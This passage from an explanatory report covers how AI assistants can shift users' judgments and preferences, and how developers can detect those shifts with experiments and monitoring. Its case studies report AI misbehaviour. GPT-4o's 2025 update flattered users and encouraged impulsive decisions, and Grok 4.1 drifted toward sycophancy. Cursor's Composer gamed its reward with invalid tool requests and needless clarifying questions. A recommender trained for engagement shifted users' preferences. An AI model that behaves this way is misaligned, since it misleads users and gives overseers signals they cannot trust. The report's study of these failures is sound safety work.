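| Before: both use the plain version | 76% | 76% |
| Test: the first group uses the warm version | 80% | 76% |
| After: both use the plain version | 72% | 76% |

An ordinary A/B test would show only that warmth raised approval by 4 points. In the post-period, people who had used the warm version approved of plain answers 4 points less often than before. Some of this drop could be irritation at the sudden change, so the developer should check whether it lasts for several weeks.

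A post-period gives no results until the test is over, which can take months. Google therefore added a second experiment, in which it randomly chose some users each day who normally saw the ordinary ads and showed them the new ones for that day only. These users and the long-term test group then saw the same kind of ads, so a difference in clicks reflected their different histories. By repeating this daily, Google could measure the learned effect as it developed. With an assistant, the one-day users might respond to the novelty of the change, so a developer could run both designs and compare the results.

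The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. Suppose people cover a fifth of the remaining distance each week. A four-week test would then show 59% of the eventual effect, and a twelve-week test 93%. (The weekly rate is invented, but Google's studies usually lasted about three months.)

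The team's full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that people became more or less willing to click ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked. Short tests missed this response, so they could make extra ads look profitable. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for long-term effects and reduced the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the reduction was good for both users and the business.

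These experiments used browser cookies to identify users. People can delete cookies, so those that last for months may belong to unusual users. The team thought this was unlikely to explain the results, because the effects tracked ad quality and passed other checks. An assistant that requires an account would mostly avoid the problem. The team presents the method as useful beyond advertising, and its logic doesn't depend on ads, but the findings are about clicks rather than judgments of answers.

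### Swapping predictions in a checkerboard pattern

Besides comparing randomly assigned groups of people, a developer can change what the system does and check whether the incoming data change in response. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a test, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD), for systems that sort a stream of items into classes. For example, a lender might use a model to predict who will repay. If approving someone encourages similar people to apply, the model's predictions affect who applies next.

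The test starts by replacing the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, it might predict that everyone above a certain income will repay and everyone below it will not. It reverses these two predictions after each trial period of 1,000 applications, so they form a checkerboard on a chart of income against time.

Next, the test compares the first 100 and last 100 applications of each trial period. For each class, it keeps one list of changes in the number of people the pattern classified correctly and another for those it classified incorrectly. In a simplified example, among people who would repay, the pattern approves 20 in the first 100 applications and 26 in the last 100, while the number it rejects falls from 20 to 18. The test then adds +6 to the correct list and −2 to the incorrect list.

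After 100,000 applications, each list contains 100 numbers. The Mann–Whitney test ranks all 200 together and checks whether the numbers in one list tend to be higher than those in the other. If they do, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, CB-PDD reports a model-induced shift. The reversals protect the test against ordinary trends, because such trends affect both lists. If incomes are rising anyway, for example, high earners become more common whether the pattern is currently approving or rejecting them.

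### How well did the checkerboard work?

The team knew of no real dataset with an established model-induced shift, so it generated artificial datasets and ran each setting 50 times. In these, each time a prediction matched a chosen target, similar items became slightly more or less common. CB-PDD detected strong effects in most settings, and longer trial periods helped because the effect had more time to build up.

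Weak effects were harder to detect. In one set of experiments, where matching predictions made similar items rarer, CB-PDD detected the two strongest effects in 94% and 100% of runs and the next strongest in 50%. It detected the weakest in only 4%, less often than it reported an effect in runs that had none (10%).

The false detection rate ranged from 0% to 20% across all the experiments, which the team considers low. However, a test at the 1% level on each of two classes should give a false result in at most about 2% of runs. A rate of 20%, or ten false results in 50 runs, is far more than chance would explain. A developer should therefore run CB-PDD on simulated data with no feedback before trusting its significance level.

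The team also added artificial feedback to real records on drinking water, loans and credit card fraud. CB-PDD was nearly perfect on the water and loan data, except for the weakest effect. It failed completely on the credit card data because only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, so most windows of 100 transactions would contain no fraud to compare.

CB-PDD worked well under most intrinsic shifts, but not under sudden ones that came more often than the pattern reversed. It could also give a false result if a group of items moved from one side of the dividing line to the other within a trial period. ADWIN, the adjustable-window method from the section on alarms, was paired with a model that caused shifts and detected all but the weakest of them, more reliably than CB-PDD did. However, ADWIN also responds to intrinsic shifts.

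Timing also matters, because once retraining or repeated use has brought a system to a stable point, the mix of items stops changing and there is no shift to detect. In one experiment, the equivalent of the lender's normal model handled some items and the checkerboard handled the rest. Detection dropped noticeably even when the model handled only a quarter of the items, because the model was pushing the data toward a stable point by itself.

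### What the forced predictions cost

A lender using the checkerboard method rejects some people who would have repaid and lends to some who can't. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires deliberately making some wrong predictions, and that another method is needed where this would be unethical or impractical.

A developer could alternate an assistant between two acceptable styles. The assistant might answer coding prompts warmly and requests for advice plainly for two weeks, then swap the styles. The developer would then check whether prompts on a topic become more common after warm answers. Users would lose little, but swapping safe medical advice for unsafe advice would be unacceptable.

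The idea has not been tested on chatbot ratings, and there is reason to doubt it would transfer easily. If two weeks of warm answers give people a lasting preference for warmth, that preference will carry over into the next two weeks and reduce the difference between trial periods. CB-PDD also measures which items arrive rather than how people judge them, so to detect a change in standards, the developer would have to collect ratings of frozen answers in every trial period.

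### Can existing records answer the question?

Checking old logs is faster than running an experiment, but the logs may not be enough to isolate the model's effect on ratings. For example, an assistant might always respond warmly to emotional messages and plainly to all others. If emotional conversations get higher ratings, the developer can't tell from the logs whether the warmth or the type of message is responsible, because the two always occur together.

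Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. If a model's prediction depends only on a person's recorded features, the records usually aren't enough to tell what effect the prediction had. The developer can solve this by having the assistant answer a random 5% of emotional messages plainly, then comparing similar messages that got different answers.

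Predictions that come in steps can also help. Suppose the assistant switches to a warm style when a message scores above 0.7 for emotion. If approval rises smoothly with the score but jumps at 0.7, the jump probably comes from the warm style. The paper also identifies cases where a complex model's predictions vary in ways that the direct link between people's features and outcomes cannot explain. All these approaches require a record of the predictions, so an assistant's developer would need to log which version and style each user received. The analysis also assumes that predictions don't change who turns up, so it doesn't cover a case like the triage system.

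### What hospitals can teach about the choice of design

Feng and colleagues compare monitoring with and without randomization for a hospital tool that predicts which patients will return within 30 days. Their example shows how a useful prediction can look wrong because doctors act on it. Suppose 60% of the patients the tool labels high-risk would return without a follow-up appointment, and 30% would return with one. If doctors give appointments to 80% of these patients, 36% return (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%). If doctors come to trust the tool and give appointments to 95%, 31.5% return. The tool then seems less accurate, although only the doctors' behavior has changed.

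A correction called inverse probability weighting gives more weight to patients who received an unusual treatment. In the first case, 20 of every 100 high-risk patients get no appointment, and 12 of those 20 return. Each had a 20% chance of getting no appointment, so each counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. The corrected number of returns is 12 × 5 = 60 per 100 high-risk patients, the rate we would see if none of them got an appointment.

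This works only if the patients without appointments resemble the others. Doctors might skip the appointment for patients who look healthier than their records suggest, and the correction would then be too low. Randomizing the appointments avoids this. Without randomization, the hospital has to assume that it recorded everything that affected both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. It also needs some patients of every kind to go without an appointment, which becomes less likely as the tool gets more accurate and doctors follow it more closely.

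The table compares the designs. The delays come from the team's simulations, in which the link between patients' features and their outcomes suddenly changed.

| Design | Bias | Delay | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the raw accuracy | Changes whenever doctors respond differently to the tool | Fastest in some cases, among the slowest in others | Care stays the same, but a faulty tool may remain in use |
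| Correct existing records | None if the records include everything relevant | Shorter than with randomization when the change affected patients without appointments | Care stays the same, with the same risk if the records are incomplete |
| Randomize appointments | None from doctors' choices | Shorter when the change affected patients with appointments | Chance partly decides who gets care |

Randomization didn't always speed up detection. It moved some patients from the more common treatment to the less common one, so changes that affected the common treatment took longer to detect. The most sensitive method that accounted for doctors' decisions checked whether the tool was overconfident about any group of patients, and it worked about equally well with and without randomization. Feng and colleagues therefore consider this method reasonable to use without randomization in this case, though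 it still depends on complete records.

The lottery can use unequal odds. In the simulations, patients were still more likely to get the recommended treatment than the alternative, but by a smaller margin than when doctors decided. An assistant's developer could similarly give a version to only a few percent of users. This raises little ethical concern if the company would be happy to release either version to everyone. If a version might harm vulnerable people, the test needs informed volunteers and a rule for stopping early, such as one based on the confidence sequences described earlier.

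### Predicting a shift before release

Experiments expose people to a system before anyone knows its effects. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating those effects first, for systems that choose which videos or articles to show.

Their method starts with records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. A neural network learns to estimate a person's current preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the team assumes a formula that converts them into choices and trains the network until its predicted choices match the real ones. To test a new system, the team uses the network to simulate a user. In each round, the new system recommends items, the simulated user picks one, and the network updates its estimate of the user's preferences.

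The next step is to compare the predicted preferences with a "safe" baseline. One baseline is the preferences the person had at the start. Another is the preferences they would develop if they saw randomly chosen items, which the team calls natural preference shifts. If $x_t$ is the item chosen at step $t$, $u_t$ the user's preferences under the new system and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the baseline, the distance is

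$$D = \sum_t E\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Each product measures how much the person values the item under one set of preferences. If someone values conspiracy videos at 9 after using the system but would have valued them at 4 without it, that step adds 5 to the distance.

The team tested this on simulated users and trained and checked the network on 10,000 ten-step histories. A system trained to maximize long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' new preferences, but −0.08 by their original ones and −1.09 by the natural baseline. Training it to do well on all three measures reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the other two scores to 6.21 and 4.57.

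Those scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company wouldn't have. When the team used the network's estimates instead, the first system's score by the natural baseline rose from −1.09 to 2.05. So the network substantially underestimated how far the system had moved people, but it still ranked the two systems correctly overall. It may be more useful for choosing between systems than for measuring the size of a shift.

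Real users could be harder to predict than simulated ones. The team designed the simulation so that a system could gain by changing preferences, and it had to assume how preferences lead to choices. Logs may also contain too little variation in what similar people saw, which is the problem Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe. The simulated records came from a mixture of recommenders, which helps. For an assistant, the equivalent would be logs from many versions, ideally with users randomly assigned to them, and researchers would need to check the estimates against an experiment.

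### Compared with what?

A random recommender is an imperfect substitute for having no recommender, because it still determines what people see, and a month of random videos could change their tastes too. The 2022 paper's ideal baseline is a user who knows about all the available content and can choose freely, but no such user exists.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the definition of influence depends explicitly on a baseline. A system $\pi$ influences someone if

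$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at time $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a system that takes no action. This is a precise definition only if we can say what inaction means. An assistant that never replies is not a realistic alternative, because its users would turn to a rival, a search engine or a friend, and each of these might change them as well.

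In the four-week experiment above, model A lowered ratings by 6 points compared with model B and by 7 compared with no assistant. If most people would otherwise have used a rival that lowered ratings by 5 points compared with no assistant, A's effect relative to that rival was only 2 points. The right comparison depends on its purpose. A company deciding whether to release A or B needs the 6-point figure, while a government that wants to know how AI is changing people's judgment needs something closer to the 7-point figure.

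The baseline isn't necessarily desirable, either. A good tutor should change what students notice and value. The 2024 paper points out that keeping people close to their natural development rules out helping them improve beyond it. In most of its examples, forbidding any influence left inaction as the only acceptable policy. An experiment can show that a model raised its users' standards, but not whether this was good for them.

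### When users influence one another

The experiment with models A and B assumes that one group's model doesn't affect the other group. This can fail if colleagues share answers or tell each other what to watch for. Suppose A lowers ratings by 6 points compared with B, but a third of this effect spreads to B's users. Group B then ends at 66 instead of 68, and the measured difference is only 4 points. Researchers call this interference or spillover. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave it to future work.

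Training can cause interference even if users never meet. If both groups' ratings train the same reward model, ratings from A's users will affect the next version that B's users get. The developer should freeze both models during the experiment or train them on separate feedback.

To limit contact between groups, the developer can assign each company or school to a single model. This requires more participants, since colleagues tend to give similar ratings. If each company has 50 users and ratings within a company have a correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many participants, or about 345 per group instead of 100.

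Some effects reach people who aren't in the experiment. Hohnhold and colleagues note that randomizing users doesn't capture how advertisers respond. Similarly, an assistant that writes its users' emails could change what the recipients consider a well-written email, and a comparison of users would miss this.

### When almost everyone has already used AI

A control group that doesn't use an AI assistant becomes harder to recruit as AI use spreads. People who have never used one are likely to differ from those who have, and even they read AI-written text. A researcher could pay regular users to stop for a month, but this would measure the effect of stopping, and years of exposure may already have changed their standards.

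Carroll and colleagues note that if earlier systems have already pushed people's preferences to an extreme, a forecast their 2022 estimator makes from today's preferences may show little further change. They propose using later choices to infer what someone originally preferred, then simulating how another system would have affected that person from the beginning. Such an estimate would be hard to check on real people because nobody recorded their original preferences.

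A company can still compare two models, but the comparison can miss a change that both cause. If A and B each lower ratings of the saved answers by 5 points, the difference between the groups is zero. For a new kind of assistant, such as one with a voice or a long memory, the company can at least delay access for a randomly chosen group and have everyone rate saved answers before anyone gets it. The delayed group will still be exposed to other AI, but not to the new feature until the delay ends.

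## Why did user ratings fail to reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and tended to validate their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later, although users who tried it before the release had seemed to like it.

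OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. The short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared in the week of the withdrawal, and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. A system prompt is easy to change but has less effect than retraining, so on Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

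User feedback may therefore have helped reveal the problem after the release. OpenAI doesn't say whether the decisive evidence was thumbs ratings, other internal signals or the public complaints, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes as a massive backlash. That still leaves the question of why the ratings didn't reveal the problem before the release.

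### How thumbs ratings became a reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

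Harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a signal based on thumbs ratings gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 8.

| Weight on thumbs ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| 25% | 7.25 | 6.50 |
| 50% | 6.50 | 7.00 |

Suppose a flattering answer scores higher than a candid one once signals that favor agreeable answers carry more than 40% of the weight. If two changes each move 25% of the weight toward those signals, a team that tests either change alone will find that the candid answer still scores higher. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes similar answers more likely. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or explained what its primary signal measures.

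### Why the test results looked good

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. Offline tests measured its performance on saved prompts, such as math and coding problems. Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

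Thumbs ratings were both a training reward and part of the test for release. If training rewards whatever earns a thumbs-up, a higher thumbs-up rate shows that the training worked, but not that the answers got better. The A/B test could still have caught a change that users disliked, but users probably liked this one.

Han and colleagues showed this more directly in a live experiment. They randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to a baseline model or to a model trained with a moderate or heavy weight on predicted heart reactions. Each version received at least a million prompts. Users gave more hearts as the weight increased. However, when the team read the answers, they found that the heavily weighted version, which would have looked best by hearts alone, had started to end conversations unnecessarily.

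An alarm set for falling approval would not have gone off in such a case. If flattery raised approval from 80% to 82%, the CUSUM score from the section on alarms would tend to fall back toward zero about twice as fast as it does with no change. A second chart designed to detect a rise to 82% would raise an alarm after about 9,000 ratings, but a developer who expects an update to improve ratings would probably take the alarm as good news.

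Using thumbs ratings twice only partly explains the failure. OpenAI doesn't report using side-by-side preferences or usage patterns as rewards in this update, yet these measures didn't prevent the release either. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people often prefer a sycophantic answer in direct comparisons too. A measure can therefore miss sycophancy even if it wasn't used in training.

### What OpenAI reported and what others added

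OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward, that the A/B results looked positive, and that it launched because of them. It is less certain what caused the sycophancy, calling its explanation an early assessment and describing user feedback as "likely amplifying the shift", so the thumbs reward may not have been the main cause. Its posts include no trial that removed one change at a time to measure each one's contribution. They also give no approval figures, so the idea that thumbs ratings rose in the A/B test is an inference from OpenAI's statement that users liked the model.

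Four OpenAI employees said that users preferred the flattering version, internally called HH, and were more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. The Decoder adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. If so, HH also did well on the product team's most important metric.

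The accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI writes that some testers found the model slightly off but that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal review.

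The comparison model may also have hidden part of the problem. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025), published two days before the release, described complaints that a 27 March update had already made ChatGPT too eager to please. If the A/B test compared the April version with that one, it measured only how much more people liked the additional flattery. Keeping the reference model fixed would not have corrected for the sycophancy it already had.

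It is still unclear why users welcomed the model in a test and rejected it days later. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that people prefer flattery in a side-by-side comparison but find it annoying once it is everywhere. Kirk and colleagues also found that a warm manner loses some of its appeal, but this took weeks in their trial, while the backlash to GPT-4o took only a few days. Public attention may have mattered more. Once everyone had the same model, people could compare examples and recognize a pattern that a single user in a small test might have taken for an odd answer. The users who complained may also have been a minority, in which case average ratings could have stayed high even after the release.

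### A test for sycophancy

OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, which would have been the most direct check. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the review.

Such a test needs saved messages for which the pleasing answer and the helpful one differ, such as a request for encouragement about a poor business plan. The developer also needs a limit on sycophancy, agreed in advance, and a grader, which can be a person or an AI model whose grades match people's. Suppose 10% of the old version's answers are sycophantic and 15% of the new version's are. About 700 messages per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so an AI grader could finish the test in a day.

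A test of this kind would probably have caught the April update, because the flattery was widespread. It might not catch a model that flatters only a few people. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard sycophancy tests often missed harmful behavior aimed at vulnerable users.

### Asking users again later

A user who gets enthusiastic support for quitting their job may press thumbs-up at once and regret the decision a month later. To detect such regret, OpenAI would have had to run the A/B test for several weeks and then contact people in both groups, including those who had stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates of GPT-4o in about a year, so its schedule had room for a four-week test without holding up every release.

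The question matters as much as the delay. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people still felt better understood by a sycophantic AI after three weeks, so asking users weeks later whether they liked ChatGPT might have produced another favorable result. Asking whether they followed its advice and whether it worked would be more useful. Many people wouldn't answer, and some outcomes take years to appear, so later ratings are better at finding common problems than rare ones.

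### Keeping one signal out of training

A developer can also use a signal only to decide whether to release a model, and never as a reward. OpenAI could have asked specialists to check a random sample of answers from the A/B test without knowing which version produced them. They would need about 1,700 answers per version to detect a fall from 80% to 76% in the share that pass. Checking all 3,400 answers at five minutes each would take about 280 hours.

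The reserved signal must have different weaknesses from the signals used in training. Return visits would be a poor choice, since flattery can increase them as well as thumbs-ups. The developer also shouldn't use the same reserved signal to choose among dozens of versions, because selection, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, could favor a version that scores well because of the specialists' mistakes.

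### When experts and users disagree

A few of OpenAI's expert testers already had doubts about the model, which gave the company one warning that didn't depend on user approval. Management had to choose between the testers' vague impression and positive results from many users, and it relied on the user results.

Such a disagreement would have been more informative if experts and users had judged the same answers, and the experts hadn't known which version was new. Staff could then have read the pairs where users chose version A's answer and experts chose version B's, looked for a common feature such as praise, and counted how often it appeared in each version. That would have replaced the experts' impression that the model was "slightly off" with a specific claim that anyone at the company could check.

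A company also needs to decide beforehand what happens when experts and users disagree. Experts can be wrong, and might object to a change that helps people because they dislike the new tone. In this case, a reasonable rule would have been to delay the release briefly and investigate, since the model was going to hundreds of millions of people.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has published

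After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, explain even small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first post, it had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

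The clearest follow-up is OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On a test using saved messages that could elicit sycophancy, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052, and the slower one scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the faster model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less often among paying users. OpenAI used the most recent GPT-4o for comparison, not the April update it had withdrawn, so these figures don't show how sycophantic that update was.

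OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5. This addresses the problem directly, but it could repeat the earlier mistake if the same grader also judged the finished model. For example, a grader that detects obvious praise but misses subtle agreement would reward subtle agreement in training and pass it in testing. OpenAI doesn't say in the system card's sycophancy section whether it used separate graders. Testing on real traffic is a useful second check, but it can't correct a fault in the grader.

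In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, a problem related to sycophancy. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking* uses conversations with an earlier model to estimate how often the new model's answers will break content policies in real use. A developer could estimate the frequency of flattery in the same way before releasing a model to any users.

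In August 2026, offline and live results disagreed again, this time in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports on the model's long conversations with simulated users, which were designed to provoke failures. The share of acceptable messages about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. The share for emotional reliance fell from 98.9% to 96.1%, which was not statistically significant. Live experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses in either area, so OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

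This is better evidence than OpenAI had in April 2025, because the live experiments tested for bad responses instead of user satisfaction. But serious conversations about self-harm are a small part of traffic, so a live test can easily miss a change in them. Whether the release fits OpenAI's promise depends on how large a decline should block a model, which the 2025 posts don't specify.

The same document describes a safer use for feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, removed identifying details, and used them to test new models. A separate AI grader with web access checked the answers, so the score didn't depend on users' approval. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on these conversations than an earlier model. The document has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

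Progress on long-term satisfaction is harder to judge. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it gave no figures and didn't describe the new measure. It also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. The withdrawn version reportedly did well on daily returns, so daily returns can't replace a measure of whether people were better off.

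OpenAI kept training on live feedback. It released GPT-5 with a router, a program that sends each message to a faster or slower model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The router only selects a model, so it has fewer ways to flatter people than a model that writes the answer.

### Grok 4.1 and the preference for agreeable answers

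Another developer, xAI, soon published both user preference results and sycophancy scores for a new model, Grok 4.1. From 1 to 14 November 2025, it quietly gave early versions to a growing share of its users and ran blind side-by-side comparisons on live traffic. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that users chose the new model over the old one in 64.78% of comparisons, and warns that sycophancy may have increased. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* cites xAI's documentation, which lists sycophancy scores of 0.19 and 0.23 for the model's two versions (lower is better).

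These scores shouldn't be compared with GPT-5's, because the companies used different tests. But they show why a developer should publish a sycophancy score next to a preference rate, since the 64.78% preference rate alone would look like a plain improvement. xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, has kept the practice, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* also has a section on sycophancy.

### Cursor trains on live reactions every few hours

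Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses live feedback in training much more openly. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. As Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains, the company uses accepted and rejected suggestions as rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

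$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions, because data from an older version would give a misleading estimate of what to change. Cursor therefore released a new version and collected data for the next training step every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and usage stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. For example, if programmers used to accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790. Programmers benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions, but most of the rise in the acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

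Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on offline tests. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

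Cursor also found two faults in the reward during training. Composer sometimes has to use tools, such as one for reading files, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool request. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples weren't penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

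Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because they are less likely to satisfy real users than to pass a benchmark. This is more convincing for code than for personal advice. A programmer often finds out within an hour that an edit doesn't work, while someone who receives bad relationship advice may never know it was bad. Even at Cursor, user reactions alone didn't stop Composer from asking too many questions. Staff found the problem because they were also tracking how often Composer edited code, a rate the reward had failed to maintain.

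## What should follow an alarm, and which changes should a model adopt?

When OpenAI's staff saw that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was misbehaving, they changed its system prompt the same night and looked for the causes afterwards. That is the right order when an assistant may be harming people. Most alarms are less urgent, and a hasty response can be useless or make things worse.

A developer can check the possible causes in order from least to most effort, starting with faults in the records and ending with experiments on users. Each check also relies on the ones before it. For example, if the log contains some ratings twice, comparing prompts from two different months would be misleading.

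### One alarm, traced to its causes

Suppose an assistant had 80% approval in spring. A CUSUM chart raises an alarm in June, and approval stays at 70% for the rest of the month. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The developer first checks the logging and the interface, and finds that a new version of the app records a second thumbs-down whenever someone edits the comment attached to the first. June's 10,000 recorded ratings consist of 7,000 thumbs-ups and 3,000 thumbs-downs, and 278 of the thumbs-downs are duplicates. Without them, approval is 7,000/9,722, or 72%.

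The next step is to check whether the prompt mix changed. In spring, 70% of ratings were for coding and 30% for personal advice, with approval of 86% and 66%. In June, the split was 60/40, with approval of 80% and 60%, or 72% overall. At the spring split, June's overall approval would have been 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%, so the change in topics explains 2 points of the 8-point drop.

The developer then checks who gave the ratings. New users' approval rate is 4 percentage points lower than experienced users' on both topics, and their share of ratings has risen from 20% to 45%. Reweighting the ratings to the old share adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 point, which brings approval to 75%. The developer should also ask a random sample of users for ratings, because dissatisfied users may have become more likely to leave them, although in this example they haven't.

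A drop in approval for the frozen reference, January's version, explains most of the remaining 5 points. That version has been receiving a small random share of conversations. With the same corrections applied, its approval fell from 78% to 74%, so the current version lost only 1 point more. With 3,000 ratings a month for the old version, a difference that small could easily be chance. Users' acceptance rate for a set of saved answers has also fallen by 4 percentage points since spring. Neither the prompts nor the answers have changed, so users have become stricter.

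The last step is to test whether the model's updates caused the drop. A randomly chosen holdout group has used January's version all year, and in June it accepts the saved answers 3 points more often than other users. The year's updates therefore caused 3 points of the 4-point drop, probably because better answers raised people's expectations. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,200 people per group if each person rates one answer, so a team with few users may have to skip this step.

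Real causes overlap more than the ones in these examples. If new users mostly ask for advice, the developer has to reweight by topic and experience together, or it will count part of the change in approval twice. The assistant may also have caused some of the change in prompts by encouraging people to ask for advice. An unexpected rise in approval deserves the same checks, since flattery or a missing thumbs-down button could cause one.

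### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause in the example | Part of the fall | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate thumbs-downs | 2 points | Fix the log and correct June's ratings |
| More requests for advice | 2 points | Reweight when comparing months, and work on advice |
| More new users | 1 point | Reweight when comparing months |
| Higher standards caused by the updates | 3 points | Re-anchor old ratings and keep the updates |
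| Higher standards with another cause | 1 point | Re-anchor old ratings |
| Current version or chance | 1 point | Collect more ratings before considering a rollback |

A rollback would recover at most 1 point, and users would lose the improvements that raised their standards. If the January version had stayed at 78%, the updates would be the likely cause of the remaining 5 points, and a rollback would make sense.

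Monitoring and training require different reweighting. To compare June with spring, the developer reweights June's ratings to match the spring mix of topics. When training the next model, the developer should instead reweight all the ratings to match the current mix, because the new model will have to answer today's prompts.

If people's choices between saved answers have changed, reweighting won't help, and the developer needs new comparisons. If the model has learned to win approval without giving better answers, more ratings of the same kind will make the problem worse. The developer should stop using that signal as a reward but can keep it on the dashboard. It could return to training once the answers users prefer are again the ones that do best on an independent check, such as blind ratings by specialists.

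### How old labels mislead a reward model

Developers often train reward models on ratings collected over many months. If raters became stricter during that time, the reward model can score later answers too low relative to earlier ones. Suppose users approved of 80% of an assistant's short answers in spring. By June, the assistant gives longer and better answers, but users have become stricter and approve of only 78%. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings will score short answers slightly higher than long ones.

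The developer can correct this by giving each period its own severity, as in the many-facet Rasch model. Subtracting that severity from the reward model's score gives the log-odds of a thumbs-up. If acceptance of a set of saved answers fell from 78% to 74% over the same months, severity rose by 0.22. The June answers would have had about 82% approval by spring's standards, so they are better than the short ones after all.

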